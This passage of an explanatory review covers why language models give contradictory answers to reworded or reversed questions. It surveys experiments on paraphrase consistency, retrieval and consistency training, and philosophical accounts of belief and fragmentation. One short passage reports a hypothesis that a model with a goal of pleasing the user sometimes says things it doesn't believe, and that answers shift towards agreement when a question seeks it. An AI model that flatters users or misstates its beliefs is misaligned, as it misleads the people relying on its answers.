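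The result depends heavily on experimental details. Accuracy was almost 100% when the names were single-token numbers such as "34", but about 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina". It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a training setting that keeps the network's weights small.

### Reversal in recent models

Newer models have much less trouble reversing real facts. Calderon and colleagues asked about each Wikipedia fact in the order of the source text and in reverse. Among the facts it could reproduce when given the preceding Wikipedia text, GPT-5 without reasoning got 82.9% of the direct questions right and 74% of the reversed ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reversed questions. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

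The gap can be small for real facts, despite the total failure in the experiments on invented people, because the internet states many real facts, though not all, in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute the persistence of the problem to Zipf's law, a pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Even trillions of tokens may contain a rare fact in only one order. They propose training on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact.

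The reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it, but a model that has learned only the forward direction could also answer these questions by checking each option. For example, if the question is which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is an option, the model only needs to know where Oasis first played. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model think of candidates and test each one.

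Calderon and colleagues also report that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning, can't recall about a quarter to a third of them. The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests that supply the original context, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly, two in each direction. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each test or question would appear to store 99.5% of the facts and recall only 75%.

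### Training on more phrasings and more text

Training on several phrasings of a fact helps models answer new phrasings, but the benefit seems limited. Training GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact helped it answer new questions that kept the fact's order, but not questions that reversed it. Elazar and colleagues further trained BERT-base on the varied patterns of three ParaRel relations, then tested it on 25 other relations. Its answers to two patterns agreed 60.9% of the time, up from 58.2%, so it evidently learned only a little about rewording in general.

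More pretraining has a larger effect. Srikanth and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion tokens. They trained each one on the same reasoning problems and tested it on human-written paraphrases. Both accuracy and consistency rose at every step. Up to 100 million tokens, consistency rose faster than accuracy alone would explain. After that, rewording accounted for a roughly constant share of the variation between right and wrong answers, so further gains in consistency were about what the gains in accuracy would produce. (The smallest model also had only about a third as many parameters as the others, which may exaggerate the first step.)

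The same family of models improved less smoothly in how consistently they filled in ParaRel's blanks. Elazar and colleagues found that answers to paraphrased prompts agreed 37.1% of the time after training on 1 million tokens, 29.8% after 10 million, 31.5% after 100 million and 50.6% after 1 billion. Accuracy rose throughout, from 11.2% to 38.0%. The answers of the model trained on 1 million tokens may have agreed mainly because it repeated a few common ones.

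Training on a specific task can produce a similar decline. When Srikanth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 5% or fewer of the examples of the reasoning task, it gave the same answer to every problem, so it was very consistent but only about 50% accurate. With more examples, its consistency fell, because it began giving different answers to different problems, which made inconsistency possible.

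Most of the inconsistency in these tests looks like incomplete learning rather than a consequence of good prediction. Models became more consistent with more pretraining, which also makes them better at predicting text. If the best prediction required different answers to these paraphrases, the better predictors should have kept giving different answers.

### Larger models and retrieved documents

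Increasing a model's size helps too, but slowly. Another approach is retrieval, where a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds. Hagström and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2023, using a retrieval model called Atlas that received 20 Wikipedia passages with each query.

| Model | Parameters | Agreement between patterns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
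| LLaMA | 7 billion | 67% | 67% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 68% | 70% |
| LLaMA | 33 billion | 70% | 75% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 71% | 75% |
| Atlas-base, no documents | 330 million | 60% | 41% |
| Atlas-base, with documents | 330 million | 74% | 80% |
| Atlas-large, with documents | 880 million | 77% | 81% |

Each doubling of LLaMA's size added only about one point of agreement. When Atlas-base had documents to draw on, it was slightly more consistent than a LLaMA model almost 200 times its size. Without them, it was no more consistent than BERT-large, although its developers hadn't trained it to work without documents.

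Retrieval can help because the retrieved passages vary less than the wording of the question. An ideal search program would return the same passages for "Anne Redpath passed away in" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in", and the model could read the answer from them. In practice, Atlas's searches were generally consistent across paraphrases, and its answers tended to be more consistent when its searches were.

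Much of the improvement probably comes from accuracy, which almost doubled, since two right answers to these questions always match. Even with Wikipedia to consult, Atlas-base gave different answers to about a quarter of the pairs, so a model's answer can depend on a question's wording even when the model has access to a document that states the fact.

### Penalising disagreement

If models are inconsistent partly because nothing in their training requires agreement, adding such a requirement should help. Elazar and colleagues did this with a consistency loss, a penalty that grows as a model's predictions for two paraphrases diverge. Let *Q*ₙ be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers after pattern *n*. The penalty adds up the differences over all pairs of patterns:

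consistency loss = sum over pairs of [D(*Q*ₙ ‖ *Q*ₘ) + D(*Q*ₘ ‖ *Q*ₙ)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If one pattern gives Showtime 90% and NBC 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the penalty is about 0.54. It would be zero if both patterns gave NBC 90%, even if the right answer were Showtime. The team therefore combined the penalty with BERT's usual training on hidden words.

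The table compares this method with the training on varied patterns alone, using the same 25 test relations.

| Training | Agreement | Accuracy | Right in every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Usual training on the patterns | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Usual training plus consistency loss | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Consistency loss alone | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |

The combined method improved all three measures on relations it had never trained on, so the model learned something more general than which answers to match. But almost half of the gain in agreement came from the usual training on the patterns. Rewarding invariance alone, as in the last row, made the model much more consistent by removing most of its ability to tell facts apart.

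Learning to treat ParaRel's patterns alike also didn't give the improved model a general ability to ignore wording. When the team trained it to answer questions about passages, it did no better on paraphrased questions than ordinary BERT.

### One diagram for equivalent premises

A penalty on disagreement needs paraphrases to compare. Liu and colleagues, who tested models on rewritten logic puzzles, tried giving the model a representation that is the same for all equivalent premises. Their method, LoGIST, uses a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart made of yes-or-no checks. For "If it is raining, then the ground is wet", it works like this:

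1. Is it raining? If not, the sentence is true.
2. If it is raining, is the ground wet? If so, the sentence is true, and if not, it is false.

The contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", produces the same diagram, provided the checks come in the same order and "if" is treated as the material conditional. A program builds such a diagram from a formal-logic version of the puzzle and removes redundant steps. A small network then turns the diagram into a list of numbers. The team trained this network to give similar lists to diagrams with the same structure and different lists to diagrams with different structures. Extra attention layers let the language model use the list while it processes the puzzle.

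Liu and colleagues trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, on 1,500 puzzles with ordinary "if ... then" rules. They tested whether the answers changed when the rules were rewritten in forms absent from the training puzzles, such as double negations. The table shows Llama's results on the version that mixes several kinds of rewriting. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, used here with a reward only for a correct final answer.

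| Training | Answers changed, without diagram | Answers changed, with diagram | Accuracy, without diagram | Accuracy, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 19.0% | 15.8% | 63.5% | 65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.9% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% | 16.6% | 62.7% | 66.8% |

The diagrams roughly halved the inconsistency under reinforcement learning. But training the model to imitate worked solutions, without diagrams, reduced it to 19.0%. Much of the inconsistency that the diagrams removed therefore came from training on final answers alone.

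The model also didn't have to recognise that the two versions were equivalent, because the program had already produced the same diagram for both. LoGIST resembles retrieval in that it supplies an input that stays fixed when the wording changes. Even when the diagrams matched, 14% to 17% of answers still changed, because of either the text or random variation.

How the model receives the diagram matters. When the team put it in the prompt as plain text, the model trained on worked solutions changed more of its answers, 21.3% instead of 19.0%. The diagram encoder also needed its special training. With the full method, Qwen's accuracy on the mixed puzzles was 62.0%. Without the encoder's special training, it was 59.5%, barely above the 59.0% it reached with no diagram.

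LoGIST doesn't require a perfect formal version of each puzzle. In one test, an untrained copy of Llama translated the puzzles into logic. Only 15.3% of its translations matched the reference exactly, though 73.6% had the right structure. Accuracy on the mixed puzzles was still 65.6%, compared with 66.8% when the team supplied the correct logic.

The gains on other puzzles were modest. With GRPO, Llama's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 65.0% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts. On ProverQA it rose from 62.6% to 65.2%, or 13 more puzzles out of 500. The team trained the language model separately on each of these sets, so only the network that encodes the diagrams had to generalise from the original puzzles.

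## Do contradictory answers reveal finely divided content, poor access or no belief?

A model that agrees that cats are mammals, but denies that it is not the case that cats are not mammals, has apparently contradicted itself. Philosophers' work on belief suggests four explanations, and each makes different predictions about the model's other answers:

| Explanation | What it claims about the model | What it predicts |
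|---|---|---|
| Fine content | It accepts one content and rejects a different one | Sentences that say the same thing get the same answer |
| Uneven access | It has the information, but only some questions bring it out | Failures depend on the kind of question, and a suitable cue removes them |
| No belief | It has no settled view on the matter | Its other behaviour doesn't consistently fit either answer |
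| Slips | It has a settled view and the ability to answer both questions, but something interferes | Errors increase with the difficulty of the wording and fall when the model works in steps |

Different flips may have different explanations, even in one model.

### Two contents, two attitudes

If the two sentences about cats have different contents, the model can accept one and reject the other without contradicting itself. People seem to do the same. In *Granularity problems*, Bjerring and Schwarz give the example of "2+2=4" and "there are infinitely many primes". Both are true in every possible world, but they mean very different things, and a child can believe the first without having heard of primes.

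However, models also change their answers between light paraphrases, and finely divided content explains these changes poorly. GPT-3.5 named one skier when asked "Who won" a medal and another when asked to provide the name of the athlete who won it. To explain this by content, the two questions would have to differ in content. Llama-3.1-8B changed some answers when only spaces and capital letters changed, so those would have to affect content too. Even giving each exact string its own content wouldn't explain every change, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

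Bjerring and Schwarz give several reasons to reject such finely divided contents. Nobody can notice that a person nearly fell without noticing that the person almost fell. When Euclid discovered that there are infinitely many primes, he didn't make a second discovery that the number of primes is infinite. And if every difference between sentences changes the content, a sentence never has the same content as its translation, so saying in English that Euclid believed there are infinitely many primes would credit him with a belief that only English can express.

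The argument from translation also applies to models. GPT-5.4 almost always gave the same answer to the questions about the Swiss votes in all four languages. If the four versions of each question had unrelated contents, this agreement would be a remarkable coincidence. Assigning a different content to every string can account for any change of answer, but it makes it hard to explain why a model's answers so often agree.

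Some philosophers model finely divided content by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones, such as worlds where 2+2=4 but there are only finitely many primes. Bjerring and Schwarz consider a simple version in which a world is any set of sentences, and a sentence is true there if it belongs to the set. "A and B" is then true wherever the set contains "A and B". This rule would be just as correct if "and" meant "or", so it doesn't explain what "and" means. Learning something amounts to adding a sentence to a list. Applied to a language model, this theory would do little more than list the sentences the model accepts, which a tester can already record.

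### A chain of small steps

An intermediate grain might avoid both problems by ignoring light rewording but distinguishing sentences whose equivalence is hard to see. Under a test Frege proposed, two sentences have the same content if nobody could regard one as true and the other as false. This test seems to provide such a grain, but its result depends on whose judgment counts. A mathematics teacher may find it obvious that *x* = ln *y* and *y* = e^*x* are equivalent when a student doesn't.

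Bjerring and Schwarz argue that no intermediate grain can work. They use a series of equations, but stacked negations show the problem too:

- Sentence 1: "Cats are mammals."
- Sentence 2: "It is not the case that it is not the case that cats are mammals."
- Sentences 3 to 11: each adds another "it is not the case that it is not the case that" to the front of the one before.

A competent reader can tell that two neighbouring sentences are equivalent when they are side by side. But sentence 11 has 20 negations, and its equivalence to sentence 1 is not obvious. Frege's test therefore implies that every sentence has the same content as its neighbour, but that the first and last have different contents. This is impossible, because if 1 has the same content as 2, 2 the same as 3, and so on, then 1 has the same content as 11.

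Drawing a line somewhere in the series doesn't solve the problem. If the content changes after sentence 6, then sentences 1 and 6 have the same content while 6 and 7 don't, although 6 and 7 are more obviously equivalent than 1 and 6 are. Making the line vague doesn't help either, because the same problem arises for a chain of sentences in which each *definitely* has the same content as the next.

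Suppose a consistency test uses this series, and a model answers yes to sentence 1, no to sentence 11, and either yes or no to each sentence between. Somewhere in the series, it must answer yes to one sentence and no to the next. So any thinker that makes a mistake at the far end also gives opposite answers to two neighbouring sentences that are obviously equivalent.

Probabilities can change more gradually, for example from 0.95 to 0.45 in ten steps of 0.05. But Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that they face a similar constraint. Let *q*(A) be a thinker's confidence in sentence A, and suppose that each sentence in a chain obviously entails the next. A thinker who respects every one of these entailments is never less confident in a conclusion than in its premise:

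*q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(A₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(Aₙ)

It follows that *q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(Aₙ), even if the entailment from the first sentence to the last would take hours to discover. So a thinker with a single set of confidence levels who respects all the obvious entailments must also respect many that are far from obvious.

We should therefore expect any limited thinker to contradict itself on some obviously equivalent inputs, and these contradictions don't show that its contents are as finely divided as strings. But such limits don't explain GPT-3.5's answers about the skiers, because both questions were easy to understand and no long chain of inferences separated them.

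Bjerring and Schwarz see two options. Researchers can study which sentences say the same thing without assigning contents to them. A consistency test does something close to this when it measures which sentences a model treats alike. Or researchers can accept contents that are too coarse or too fine and explain the awkward cases in some other way.

### One body of information, unevenly available

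*Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) describes why the philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepted coarse contents. On his account, to believe something is, roughly, to be in a state that under optimal conditions occurs only when that thing is true, and because it is true. If P entails Q, then Q is true whenever P is, so a state that tracks P also tracks Q. Anyone who believes P therefore believes everything that follows from it, including all its equivalents.

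It seems plainly false that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A first-year student can believe the axioms of arithmetic without believing Fermat's Last Theorem. Stalnaker explained such cases in two ways.

One explanation is ignorance about words. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), imagines walking around in a T-shirt and remarking, "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". The speaker is sure that it's warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, and is ignorant only of the Fahrenheit scale. But this can't be the whole explanation. A student may know that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth and that its rules lead from truths to truths. These facts entail that every theorem expresses a truth, so on Stalnaker's account the student should know that too.

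His other explanation is fragmentation, the idea that a person can have several belief states at once, each guiding behaviour in different situations. The philosopher David Lewis recalled believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could use each belief on its own because he hadn't put them together.

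Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use phone books to show that how information is arranged affects how easily it can be accessed. A reverse phone book lists the same names and numbers as an ordinary one, but in order of number, which makes it easy to find out who has a given number. Memory can work like this too. Elga and Rayo imagine a man called Jack who, when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, replies at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but can't come up with her name when asked who lives in 23-H.

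The reversal curse in language models follows a similar pattern.

### An access table for three wordings

Elga and Rayo represent such a mind with an access table. Each row gives a situation, such as being asked a certain kind of question, and the information available in it. An invented model that makes the mistake about cats might have this table:

| Question | Information available | Predicted answer |
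|---|---|---|
| "Are cats mammals?" | Cats are mammals | Yes |
| "Is it true that cats are mammals?" | Cats are mammals | Yes |
| "Is it not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals?" | Cats are mammals, but not how the two negations combine | A guess |

In the third row, the model still has the fact about cats but lacks the information that the statement in the question is true exactly when "cats are mammals" is true. Elga and Rayo's 2021 paper treats such facts about how logical words work as information that can be available in one row and missing from another.

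Missing information, however, predicts hesitation or guessing rather than a reliable "no". To predict a reliable "no", the third row would have to contain false information, for example that the statement means cats are not mammals. Access tables allow for this. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless one. A table can distinguish this witness from one with the opposite pattern because it records which belief guides which task, whereas saying that the witness believes both things would be equally true of either.

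The table about cats would be useful if it applied to more than three questions. Its first two rows could merge into one for questions without negation. It might then predict that the model will answer a plain question about whales correctly but have trouble with a doubly negated one.

If every wording needed its own row, the table would merely list the model's answers without explaining them, and a tester could write such a table for any model, however erratic. Elga and Rayo recognize this danger and want rows fine enough to capture as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically.

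To apply this standard to a model, one could write the table using half of the test questions, then use it to predict the answers to the other half. The table should predict better than a forecast based only on the model's overall error rate. A table based on stacked negations would probably pass this test for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, since they caused more than half of its failures in CRTBench. A table for GPT-3.5's answers about skiers probably wouldn't pass, because the words "Please provide the name" don't make one skier a more likely answer than another.

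Elga and Rayo also deny that a person believes something whenever it is available in at least one row of an access table. They think it is appropriate to ascribe a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people expect from someone who has it. By that standard, one right answer among many wrong ones is poor evidence that a model knows a fact, contrary to the reading in *Same Question, Different Answers*.

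### Can a fragmented thinker be logical?

A theory that lets any information be missing from any row could be used to excuse any failure of logic. Elga and Rayo therefore require that, if a thinker understands "and", "or" and "not", each row must contain the correct information about how these words apply to the sentences the thinker is attending to.

They illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. Moriarty offers him a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. Let S mean that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

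((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

Watson can't tell at a glance whether this is possible, so he takes it in parts:

1. "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is true.
2. "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is true.
3. If W is true, "not (W and S)" requires S to be false.
4. The whole sentence therefore requires S to be both true and false, so Watson declines the bet.

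At each step, he attends to a few short sentences, which makes another piece of logical information available to him, and he retains it for later steps. He does this without learning anything about the weather.

This looks much like what happens when a model reasons in writing. High reasoning effort made GPT-5.4-mini much more consistent on contrapositives, although it received no further facts. But in Elga and Rayo's simple version, each step permanently updates Watson's whole table. A model's written steps help only while they remain in its context, and they don't change the model for the next user.

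Bjerring and Tang object that each fragment is still perfectly logical. If a fragment contains a few premises and the rules of inference, it also contains every consequence of those premises, however complicated. If a defender divided the mind so finely that no fragment contained even two premises and a rule, the theory would no longer predict even simple inferences. A person might know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, without being able to conclude that it has many fountains.

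A defender could also say that a thinker knows a rule in general but doesn't recognize a particular case of it. Bjerring and Tang reply that someone who understands the sentences involved should recognize the case, and they ask what could explain the failure. A language model could plausibly fail because, without written reasoning, it has a fixed number of layers in which to interpret a question and choose the first word of its answer. But this is a limit on how the model processes information, and it doesn't require the information to be in separate parts.

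Schwarz raises a related problem for fragmentation accounts of people. A weak chess player may know how every piece can move but fail to see that a move allows checkmate two moves later. The player can typically combine two or three of the relevant facts but not seven or eight, and a simple division into fragments doesn't explain why. Schwarz suggests that the difficulty often lies in retrieving information in the format a task requires. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also treats fragmentation and the processing of representations as distinct accounts of limited access.

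### Does an inconsistent model believe anything?

Explaining the contradictions by uneven access assumes that the model has information to access. A sceptic can reply that the model has no view about cats at all and only produces different answers to different strings. To assess this reply, we need an account of what would count as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the network. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but it is unclear that a model cares about money. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and edit a model's internal states far more easily than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like internal state, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

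- **Accuracy:** on settled questions that the model should know about, the state mostly marks true sentences as true.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together logically and survive rewording. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
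- **Use:** the model relies on the state to decide what to write.

No single criterion is enough to establish belief. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had classified statements about common facts as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had found something that only coincided with truth in the original data. Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, because a probe that tracked whether most Westerners believe a sentence could also give fairly coherent verdicts.

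These criteria apply to internal states, so contradictory answers don't by themselves show that a model has no beliefs. If the state marks both sentences about cats as true and the model still denies one, the model is failing to use that state when it answers. Laubrock's pretrained models may be examples, since they had information about truth that their answers didn't reflect. If the state changes with the wording, it fails the coherence criterion.

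That criterion also assumes an answer to the question of how finely content is divided. Herrmann and Levinstein want degrees of belief to follow the laws of probability, at least approximately, and those laws give logically equivalent sentences the same probability. A thinker could therefore fail the criterion despite having settled attitudes, if its contents are so finely divided that logically equivalent sentences can differ in content. They don't demand perfect coherence, since people don't have it either, but they don't specify how much is enough.

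Their account of use suggests a better test than repeating the question. They imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers alter the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. A tester without access to the network could do something similar by asking for advice that depends on a fact the model has given contradictory answers about. If the advice consistently fits one of those answers, that is evidence of a settled view. If the advice changes whenever the question is reworded, the case for belief is weaker.

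Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that models represent the world, but they call instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. The threat is most direct if having beliefs just means behaving in ways that beliefs best explain. It also arises if beliefs are internal states, because those states have to guide behaviour reliably. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies.

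One proposal is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. On this view, a model playing chess wants to win, while the same model writing a poem in another conversation has no interest in chess. This is reasonable for long tasks, where many moves or sentences fit one goal. It helps little with consistency tests, where a conversation is often one question and one answer, because positing a new agent for every wording explains no more than an access table with a new row for every wording. The proposal also doesn't explain contradictions within a conversation, which Holliday and colleagues found in leading models of 2023 and 2024.

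The other reply is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. If so, when its answers change, they should shift towards what the user seems to want. That fits the models that became more likely to answer yes when a question sought agreement, but it doesn't fit the answers about the skiers, because neither wording of the question hints at a preferred answer.

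Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for more research on how stable models' behaviour is. Their discussion of software agents shows why short questions may be a poor guide to whether a model has beliefs. An agent that divides a programming job into parts, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails is easy to describe as having beliefs about the code, but its goals come from the user and it may keep no memory between sessions. Millière and Buckner report a compromise by David Chalmers, who proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble human beliefs and desires but lack some of their features.

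Contradictory answers are more convincing as evidence that a model lacks a belief about a particular question than that it has no beliefs at all. Someone who knows little about skiing might guess one winner of a race today and another tomorrow, and we would conclude only that this person has no belief about who won. GPT-3.5 got most of the downhill questions wrong, and both it and BERT-large were less consistent where they were wrong, which suggests that models are often guessing when they contradict themselves.

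Even if a model has beliefs, incoherence among them may not be a fault. Hofweber and colleagues argued in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not others. One possible reason is that predicting text well can require different answers to different wordings of a question, whereas an assistant should answer truthfully however the question is worded.

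### Slips in people and models

People contradict themselves too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. A tired person may misread a double negation that they are able to understand. But if we can call any mistake a slip, doing so explains nothing, just as an access table with too many rows explains nothing. We need an independent account of what interferes, and the errors should decrease when that interference does.

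There is such evidence for some flips. Reasoning in steps makes models more consistent on nested negations and contrapositives. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, blocking the attention heads behind the shortcut also reduced errors with "not", although many remained.

The best-known human case is an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group was given the same options, described in terms of deaths. Only 22% of them chose the option in which 400 people would die for certain over a one-in-three chance that nobody would die.

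The wording of survey questions has similar effects on people. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 54% of Americans with an opinion said that the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy. But when the question was whether it should *allow* them, 75% said no.

These studies gave each wording to different people, so no one answered both versions. If the groups were comparable, though, the results imply that at least 50% of people would have switched between the two versions of the disease problem, and at least 21% would have refused both to allow the speeches and to forbid them. The true shares could be higher, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Tests of models usually count every switch, so their flip rates aren't directly comparable with the gap between two groups of people.

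The wordings may also not be equivalent. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", and a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. These effects concern choices and opinions, where emphasis can reasonably matter, so they don't show that half of all people would change their answer to a factual question when it is rephrased.

Stacked negations provide a closer parallel. In 1979, the psychologists Peter Wason and Shuli Reich studied the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take it to mean we should treat every head injury, however trivial. But "No missile is too small to be banned" means we should ban every missile, however small, so by the same pattern the sentence about head injuries means we should *ignore* every one. Readers seem to lose track of the negations and settle on the sensible message. GPT-4 made similar errors with the cipher,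 since it too favoured likely sentences.

The similarity between models and people has limits. Zhou and colleagues' pretrained models performed close to chance on prompts with a single "not", such as the one about an animal that is not an amphibian. The study didn't test people, but most adults would presumably find these prompts easy.

The best evidence comes from giving people and models the same items. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on survey questions with changes known to shift people's answers, such as swapping "allow" and "forbid". The models generally didn't shift as people do, and they were also sensitive to changes such as typos, which had no significant effect on people. So these models' errors differed from human ones in both kind and size, though all nine models are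 now old.

People who see both versions of the disease problem can work out that if 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die. If a model's contradictions are slips, it should likewise be able to correct them when given both wordings together. Putting related questions together almost eliminated the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, but often failed to remove the contradictions about "might not" and "not must" that Holliday and colleagues found.
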